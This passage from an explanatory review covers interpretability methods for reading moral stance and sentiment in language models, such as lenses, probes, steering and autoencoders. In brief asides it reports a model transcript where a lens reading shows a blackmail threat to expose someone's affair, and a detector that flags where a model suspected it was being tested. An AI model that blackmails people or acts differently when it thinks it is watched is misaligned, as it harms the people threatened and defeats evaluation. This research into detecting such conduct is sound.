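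Hidden states gave less stable results. Cho and colleagues computed a moral direction and a price direction as differences of means. In the Qwen model, the correlation between readings along the two directions was 0.37 in layer 9 and −0.80 in layer 17. A researcher could conclude that the model associates goodness with high prices or with low ones, depending on the layer.

Cho and colleagues also intervened on the moral direction while the models rated grammar and price. Ordinary ablation didn't work reliably, so they subtracted the moral reading twice:

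new state = *h* − 2 × (*h* · *d*) × *d*

This reverses the reading, which is a more drastic change than removing it. In the Qwen model, it raised the correlation between estimated and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, depending on the layer, so the moral direction evidently affects price ratings. Cho and colleagues suspect that the mixing begins with training text that uses the word "good" for deeds, sentences and objects alike. A shared mechanism like the one Liga and colleagues describe would also help explain the mixing, but neither study tested that link.

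### Controls for a moral measurement

These results suggest a set of comparisons for anyone who measures moral stance, whether with a logit difference, a lens, a probe or single heads:

- Other norms in the same form. The comparison texts should concern manners, prudence or evidence, and should have the same sentence structure, ending and answer words as the moral ones. In a pilot with the smallest Llama model, head effects were on average 2.25 times as large on moral pairs as on neutral pairs with other endings and answer words. Against pairs about other norms with the same ending and answer words, the figure was 1.03.
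- The cue word on its own. The researcher should take the reading with "morally", without it and with another word such as "socially", and also add "morally" to phrases that have no moral content. If the harvest still gets a high reading, the measurement responds to the word.
- Good and bad luck. Pairs about winning and losing a raffle show whether a reading responds to conduct or to anything pleasant or unpleasant that happens to someone. Accidents and illnesses that are as upsetting as the moral cases, but nobody's fault, would test for emotional charge.
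- Labels from people who don't know the hypothesis. Liga and colleagues' annotators led them to drop 15 of 242 pairs, in which a second standard seemed as relevant as the intended one.
- A fair selection. A researcher who chooses heads, layers or words because they do well on moral pairs should test them on new pairs, and then repeat the whole selection for another norm. Ten heads that Liga and colleagues chose on half of the moral pairs had a share 1.04 times as large on the other moral pairs as on other norms, with the cue word. Ten heads that they chose on other norms favoured new pairs about those norms by 1.01. The slight preference for moral pairs therefore tells us nothing about morality.

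The simplest summary is the reading's gap on moral pairs minus its gap on matched pairs about other norms. If the difference is close to zero, the reading may still be useful, but as a measure of approval in general.

### Topic, verdict and stance

A reading that passes these tests could still be measuring whether the model recognises a moral topic, predicts a verdict or holds a stance. The model recognises a moral topic if it can tell that a text concerns right and wrong, whatever the verdict. It predicts a verdict if it gives "wrong" a higher probability than "acceptable" as the next word. To hold a stance, it would have to judge the same act the same way however the act is described or asked about, so one prompt can't show that it holds one.

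In another steering experiment, Liga and colleagues separated topic from verdict by adding the difference of means between moral phrases and phrases about other norms. All 14 models became more likely to call a matter moral, but they also judged every kind of phrase less favourably. A direction for the topic of morality is therefore not a direction for moral approval. The directions of Yu and colleagues and the probes of Reblitz-Richardson are best understood as measuring topic, while the score that Liga and colleagues computed from approving and disapproving words measures the verdict.

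A model's verdict on a statement often doesn't show its moral stance. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 16 models whether they agreed with proposals about 14 dilemmas, worded as "They should" or "They should not". Four small models agreed with 24% of the "should" statements and disagreed with 77% of the "should not" statements. If disagreeing with "should not" counts as support for the act, their support rose from 24% to 77% when the wording changed. But the models disagreed with about three quarters of the statements in either form, which suggests a habit of disagreeing more than a view on the dilemmas.

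Elkins and Chun also had people read a sample of the replies. The agree-or-disagree count overstated real endorsement by 38%, and in 13% of the replies the reasoning contradicted the stated decision. The commercial models were mostly more stable, but agreement between models fell from 73% for "should" to 59% for "should not".

Longer stories show a similar problem. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on nearly 3,000 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts, about as much as the models varied when the researchers repeated the same question. Retelling the story from another point of view, or without the forum's usual phrases, altered 24.3%.

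The verdict depended most on how the question was asked. The researchers compared three formats, including the story alone without instructions, and a model gave the same verdict in all three for only 35.7% of cases. Part of this disagreement comes from the labels, because another model had to sort the free replies into five categories. Two people who sorted a sample of the replies agreed on only 66% of them, but on 89% when they only had to decide whether a reply blamed the narrator. A coarser verdict is therefore easier to measure reliably.

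Stability under one kind of change doesn't guarantee stability under another. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model whose answers became consistent across orders of presentation after training. On a separate test, in which each side of a conflict tells the story once, the model took the narrator's side both times in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training. It also became slightly more willing to accept a user's framing of the problem. Before claiming that a model holds a moral stance, a researcher should therefore let each party tell the story, ask both whether the act was right and whether it was wrong, and check that the model blames the same person in its free replies.

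## Finding what output words leave out

A logit difference or a lens can only detect the part of a hidden state that makes particular words more likely. If that part contains most of the information about a concept such as disapproval, a lens that shows no disapproval is good evidence that the model isn't representing any. If it contains little of that information, the model may still represent disapproval in a form the lens can't detect.

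### How much of a concept is linked to words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues measured this for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They first computed a vector for each concept without using the lens. They gave the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, took the hidden state just before the reply, and subtracted the average hidden state for 100 other concepts.

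The researchers then split this concept vector in two using lens vectors, the directions that the Jacobian lens assigns to single tokens. They searched for the combination of 16 lens vectors, all in positive amounts, that came closest to the concept vector. This combination is the word-linked part of the concept, and subtracting it from the concept vector leaves the remainder.

In the median case, the word-linked part had only 6% to 7% of the concept vector's variance, which here means its squared length. The part's length relative to the whole vector is the square root of that share, or about a quarter. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, warns that a share of variance is not a share of the model's dimensions or its information.

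A part with little variance can still have all of the effect on the answer words. Suppose the toy model's vector for praise is (0, 1.0, 3.9). Adding it to a hidden state raises the logit difference by 2.0. All of that increase comes from the second number, the only one that affects "good" and "bad", even though it makes up just 6% of the vector's squared length (1 ÷ 16.2).

To see which part matters in Claude, the researchers asked it to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. If it was going to say "soccer", they swapped the amounts of "soccer" and "rugby" in its hidden states. A state with 3 units along the soccer vector and 0.5 along the rugby vector would end up with 0.5 and 3, and nothing else in it would change. The new item was never one of Claude's ten most likely answers before the swap.

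| What the researchers swapped | New item among the top five outputs |
|---|---|
| Pure lens vectors | 88% |
| Word-linked parts of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainders | 5% |

Holding the relevant lens readings at their original values eliminated even the 5%. The remainder had therefore worked only by causing later layers to produce the word-linked part again.

These percentages don't show how much each part contributes in normal operation, because the researchers rescaled all the changes to the same size. In the toy model, stretching the word-linked part (0, 1.0, 0) to the length of the whole vector would raise its effect from 2.0 to about 8. Lens vectors are also defined as directions that make a model say a word, so we should expect them to control what it names.

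Another of their experiments is more informative because the swapped word wasn't the answer. In each of its 90 questions, the model had to work out an unspoken word, such as "China", before it could answer. The researchers computed a vector for the unspoken word from other prompts that implied it, and 10% to 15% of the vector's variance was word-linked. When they swapped the word-linked part for that of another country, the model gave the other country's answer on 61% of the questions. When they swapped the remainder instead, it did so on 28%, or 6% with the lens readings held fixed. The model therefore also reasons with the word-linked part.

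Neither experiment included sentiment or moral concepts. The closest evidence on sentiment comes from fourteen tasks on which Gurnee and colleagues tested a model while removing the hidden state's components along the ten most active lens vectors at each token. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while sentiment classification hardly changed. This doesn't show that sentiment lies outside the word-linked part, because the researchers didn't remove the vectors for the model's ten most likely output tokens, which would usually include the answer. But the result does suggest that a model can classify a review without representing other words about it, such as "disappointed", in its middle layers.

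### Repeating the experiments on open models

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the paper. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes a replication by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. The three fitted a Jacobian lens to the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 short texts.

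Swapping lens vectors had a weak but positive effect on what the model named. Reading the hidden word and swapping it both worked in tests with prompts in several languages and with misspelled words. Tests with rhymes and arithmetic failed, and Nanda and colleagues say this could be due to their own errors or the weaker model.

In two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer's vector always worked better than swapping the unspoken word's vector. "France" and "Paris" might therefore simply share a direction for Frenchness, with the model never taking a separate step through "France". In Claude, swapping the unspoken word took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which is evidence against this explanation for Claude. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy for Qwen to need two steps. He accepts the paper's central claim, but expects the lens to miss some concepts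 and detect others that aren't there, and recommends it more for generating hypotheses than for confirming them.

The replication doesn't report splitting concept vectors into two parts, so the figure of 6% to 7% comes only from Anthropic's own models. The *J-Space* article tried the lens on Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. After "the animal that spins webs has", the lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, before the logit lens showed anything similar. The article didn't replace "spiders" with another word, so the result confirms only that the lens can read the word.

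Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, intervened on Minerva-7B, an open Italian and English model. They wrote prompts that assumed a falsehood and looked for cases where the model repeated it even though the lens ranked the true word highly. Removing the false word's lens vector restored the correct answer in 11 of 25 such cases. Removing a random vector, an unrelated word's vector or the true word's vector restored it in none. They also trained a probe that told true from false with 77% accuracy, but removing the probe's direction didn't restore the correct answer in any case.

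They take this as further evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can read, but their comparison is uneven. Removing the false word's vector makes that word harder for the model to output, and vectors taken directly from the unembedding matrix also worked. But removing a direction for truth deletes information the model would need to correct itself. A fairer test would have added the probe's direction to push the hidden state towards "true".

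### Properties that a model uses without naming them

A model may be using a concept even when the word for it is missing from a lens reading. Gurnee and colleagues demonstrated this by giving Claude the same passage after each of two instructions. One was to predict the next word, which requires using some property of the text, such as its tense. The other was to name that property. They compared the lens readings at the passage's tokens in the two cases.

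In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. When asked for that word, the model gave "unacceptable", but "adjective" was not among the lens's top ten words at any token. When the model was asked what part of speech would come next, its answer was correct, and words for "adjective" appeared in the top ten at three tokens. Similarly, for a passage set in the past, "past" appeared only when the model was asked when the events took place. Four more examples cover dialect, register, grammatical number and tone. In every one, the predicted word fitted the property under both questions. For instance, the model continued a passage in British spelling with "colour".

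These six examples are hand-made, but a larger experiment supports them. The model had to continue eleven passages with lines of a fixed width, and it broke its lines at about the right column although the lens showed essentially no numbers. When the researchers asked for the length of a line in one passage, numbers appeared at twenty tokens and the model answered 46. When they swapped the lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties, the answer changed to 65, but the model still broke its lines in the same places. To break lines, the model thus used the length in a form that the lens could not detect or alter.

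Conversely, a word can appear in the lens when the model doesn't use it for the task. After Spanish passages, "Spanish" appeared whether or not the question concerned the language. Swapping it for "French" changed the famous author the model named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when the task was just to continue the passage, the model still wrote in Spanish despite the swap.

A model could therefore continue a hostile review in a hostile tone without "negative" appearing in the lens output. Asking "What does the reviewer think?" might make the word appear, but only if the question comes before the review, because a hidden state can't depend on later tokens. The reading then comes from a model that has been asked for an opinion. This can change conclusions about moral stance, since "wrong" may appear only because the question raised the issue. A report should give readings with and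 without the question.

A lens can also fail to show a difference for more ordinary reasons. Davide and Collovà gave Minerva 124 pairs of prompts across twelve categories of professional risk, each pair made up of a risky request and a harmless version of it. For every prompt, they subtracted the highest lens score among words of caution from the highest among words of compliance. After correction for multiple tests, this score distinguished the two versions in only two categories. In the other ten, the model may not have recognised the risk, the word lists may have been poor, or about ten pairs per category may have been too few.

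### Words that come from the instructions

A lens can also show a concept that doesn't apply to the text. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python, or that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense. They compared the lens score for the imagined property with the score from a probe trained on texts that really had it. They removed the word-linked part from the probe so the two measurements would not overlap.

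Telling the model to think about a property typically raised the lens score by several standard deviations, but the probe's reading stayed within about one standard deviation of normal. Texts that actually had the property raised the probe's reading by three to six standard deviations. For a sentence in the past tense, the probe's reading rose by six, while "past" stayed far down the lens's list.

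A concept can appear in the lens merely because the prompt mentions it. When the model copied an unrelated sentence, a concept named in the prompt reached the top of the lens on most trials, and telling the model not to think about the concept made little difference. So a moral prompt that contains "harm" could produce "harm" in the lens even if the act harms nobody. One control is to use the same words in a prompt about something harmless. Another is to train a probe on the text's actual properties, using labels that don't depend on those words.

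### Concepts that span several tokens

Because lenses score single tokens, a concept such as "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, which a reader has to connect. Moral phrases like "breach of trust" and mixed sentiments like "damning with faint praise" would have the same problem. Nanda adds that many models split numbers into digits, so a model may well have a direction for twenty-two but no token for it. He also suspects that a concept may not use a shared direction if only one part of the model writes it and only one part reads it.

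The vocabulary therefore limits what a lens can show. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for several Chinese phrases that mean "what does it mean" or "this sentence". Nanda and colleagues found these phrases in the lens after ambiguous text, such as crossword clues, wordplay and lines of verse. The model normally recognised the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." When they subtracted the phrases' vectors from its hidden states, it praised the nutritional value of eggs instead. They chose the prompts and sample replies by hand and call the finding preliminary. If it holds up, it matters for measuring sentiment, because a model may take a similar step when it detects that praise is sarcastic. A model with a mostly English vocabulary might have no single token through which a lens could show that step.

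The template lens avoids the problem by computing vectors for whole words from passages that lead up to them. Gurnee and colleagues tested it on 126 questions whose unspoken word had one to four tokens. The Jacobian lens found one-token words well but did much worse on longer ones, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. Swapping the template lens's vector for Tchaikovsky with its vector for Beethoven also changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the vectors for the first fragments of the names, "tch" and "beeth", didn't produce this change.

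The method needs a list of words in advance and a few hundred runs of the model for each. Some irrelevant words ranked highly in many texts, and the researchers removed them. At the last layer, the lens's top ten words included the word the model was about to write only 67% of the time. The choice of passages is also a risk for moral terms such as "unforgivable", because if most of its passages describe betrayal, the vector may respond to betrayal in general.

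### Who feels what, and about whom

A lens reading is a list of words without grammar. It may contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model connects them. Researchers call this connection binding, and most claims about sentiment or moral stance depend on it. "The waiter was rude but the chef was wonderful" could produce the same list as "The chef was rude but the waiter was wonderful". From "wrong", "lie", "doctor" and "patient", we can't tell who lied, or whether the disapproval belongs to the narrator, a character or the reply the model is about to write.

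In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues wrote nine messages in which a user mentions a recent death while asking for practical help, for example with preserving a relative's letters. While the chat model was still reading the message, words such as "sorry", "grief" and "sympathy" were at or near the top of the lens's word list. These words probably reflected the assistant's coming condolences more than the user's feelings, though someone who saw only the list might take them as a measurement of the user's sadness. When the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, read the same messages, the words were weaker during the message and reached the top during the reply.

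A lens reading can also reveal an attitude without showing what it is about. Researchers asked Claude to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and lower food costs, then wrote the start of a reply that picked the option it had rejected. Immediately after that text, "BUT" in capitals was strong in the lens, much stronger than after the option Claude preferred or after a factual error. In 88% of cases, the model still went on to argue for the option it had rejected. This looks like an objection that the model didn't express. However, "BUT" doesn't show what the objection is or whether it is moral, and a score based on "wrong" and "acceptable" could have missed it.

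Counting words doesn't help much either. After Claude had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the lens already showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". So finding "cruel", "brutal" and "vicious" together may be only one piece of evidence. Unrelated words displace each other. In lists of unrelated words, the lens showed about six of the words read so far at any point, and only one or two in a single layer. When a list switched from animals to colours, the animals disappeared from the lens within a few words. If a review praises the food but ends with a complaint about parking, a reading at its last token might show little of the praise.

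Minimal pairs that swap the roles, such as "The waiter insulted the guest" and "The guest insulted the waiter", can test for binding. If a score is the same for both sentences, it can't support a claim about whom the model blames. Measuring at each person's tokens may help, though a model can also store information about a person at a later comma or full stop.

### Early layers and unreadable lists

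At some tokens in the middle layers, the top words from the Jacobian lens make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these readings are noise, concepts without a token, or meaningful content that people fail to recognise, and they haven't measured how often they occur. Researchers who discard such readings should state how many they discarded, because the ones they keep may come from unusually simple passages.

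In roughly the first third of the layers, nearly all readings are like this. Either these layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or the lens can't decode what they contain. An experiment that didn't use the lens provides some evidence that the model itself changes after these layers. The researchers took sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]" and replaced the vector for the country's name with a mixture of two countries' vectors. In early layers, the hidden state shifted gradually as they changed the mixture. From 38% of the way through the network, where the lens becomes readable, the hidden state stayed close to that of one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

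This suggests that the model settles on an interpretation there, but early layers still contain useful information. The sentiment direction that Tigges and colleagues found in GPT-2 was already present in the first layer, at least for single adjectives. The truth probe for Minerva reached its 77% at layer 10 of 32. A probe is therefore a better choice than a lens for early layers, although "not happy" may still look happy at that depth.

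### Describing a hidden state in sentences

A sentence can express what a list of words can't, such as "the guest is angry with the waiter". Three methods produce free text from a hidden state:

- Patchscopes copies the hidden state into another prompt, which asks the same model to describe it.
- An activation oracle is a model that researchers train to answer questions about hidden states.
- A natural language autoencoder consists of two models trained together. One describes the hidden state in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the hidden state from the description.

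Gurnee and colleagues point out that these methods take much more compute than a lens and can produce details that aren't in the hidden state. For example, if a hidden state indicates only an angry restaurant review, the model describing it might add a rude waiter because many angry reviews mention one. An autoencoder's training doesn't fully prevent this, because its two models can learn to use a false phrase as a code for something else. The reconstruction is then good even though the description is wrong.

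The researchers built an alternative, the oracle lens, to reduce this risk. They trained one model to convert phrases into template vectors and then froze it. They then trained a second model to propose phrases whose vectors, added in positive amounts, come as close as possible to the hidden state. Because the first model can't adapt to the second, the two can't develop a private code. In the blackmail transcript, the oracle lens gave "blackmail him by revealing" and "expose his affair and", which show what the threat is and whom it targets.

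In Claude Haiku 4.5, ten such phrases accounted for 31% of the variance in rescaled hidden states, leaving 69% undescribed. The researchers suspect that the oracle lens produces less invented content than an autoencoder, but they don't report a test of this. At most tokens the phrases resemble the text that follows, but at full stops, line breaks and the ends of messages they are often comments on the situation. A hostile phrase could therefore be a prediction of the reviewer's next words or something closer to an assessment of the review.

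An autoencoder flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6 as signs that the model suspected it was being tested. A simple score based on the lens's readings for "fictional" and "simulation" separated these from a sample of other positions with an AUC of 0.853. Nanda considers this agreement only modest support for both methods, because both probably rely on the structure of the model's word vectors and could share errors.

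In another comparison, an auditing model judged 18 claims about what Claude had represented in six transcripts, using either lens readings or an autoencoder's descriptions. The two methods did about equally well on four transcripts. On the other two, the lens scored 4.5 and 6.0 out of 10, and the autoencoder scored 10.0 and 9.9. But the autoencoder had an advantage, because the correct answers came from an earlier study that had used it.

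In one of those two transcripts, a user wrote in English about despair and drinking vodka at night, and the model replied in Russian. According to the autoencoder's descriptions, the model represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The lens showed no Russian-specific words that early. Either the lens failed to detect this representation or the autoencoder's descriptions were wrong, perhaps because the rest of the text they contained already concerned a similar story. The scoring counted the autoencoder as right, but the comparison doesn't show which explanation is correct.

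A researcher can test a description by running the same method on both versions of a minimal pair. For the message about Tylenol, the description should mention danger when the dose is 8,000 milligrams but not when it is 1,000. If both descriptions mention an anxious user even though the message is cheerful, that detail probably comes from the describer.
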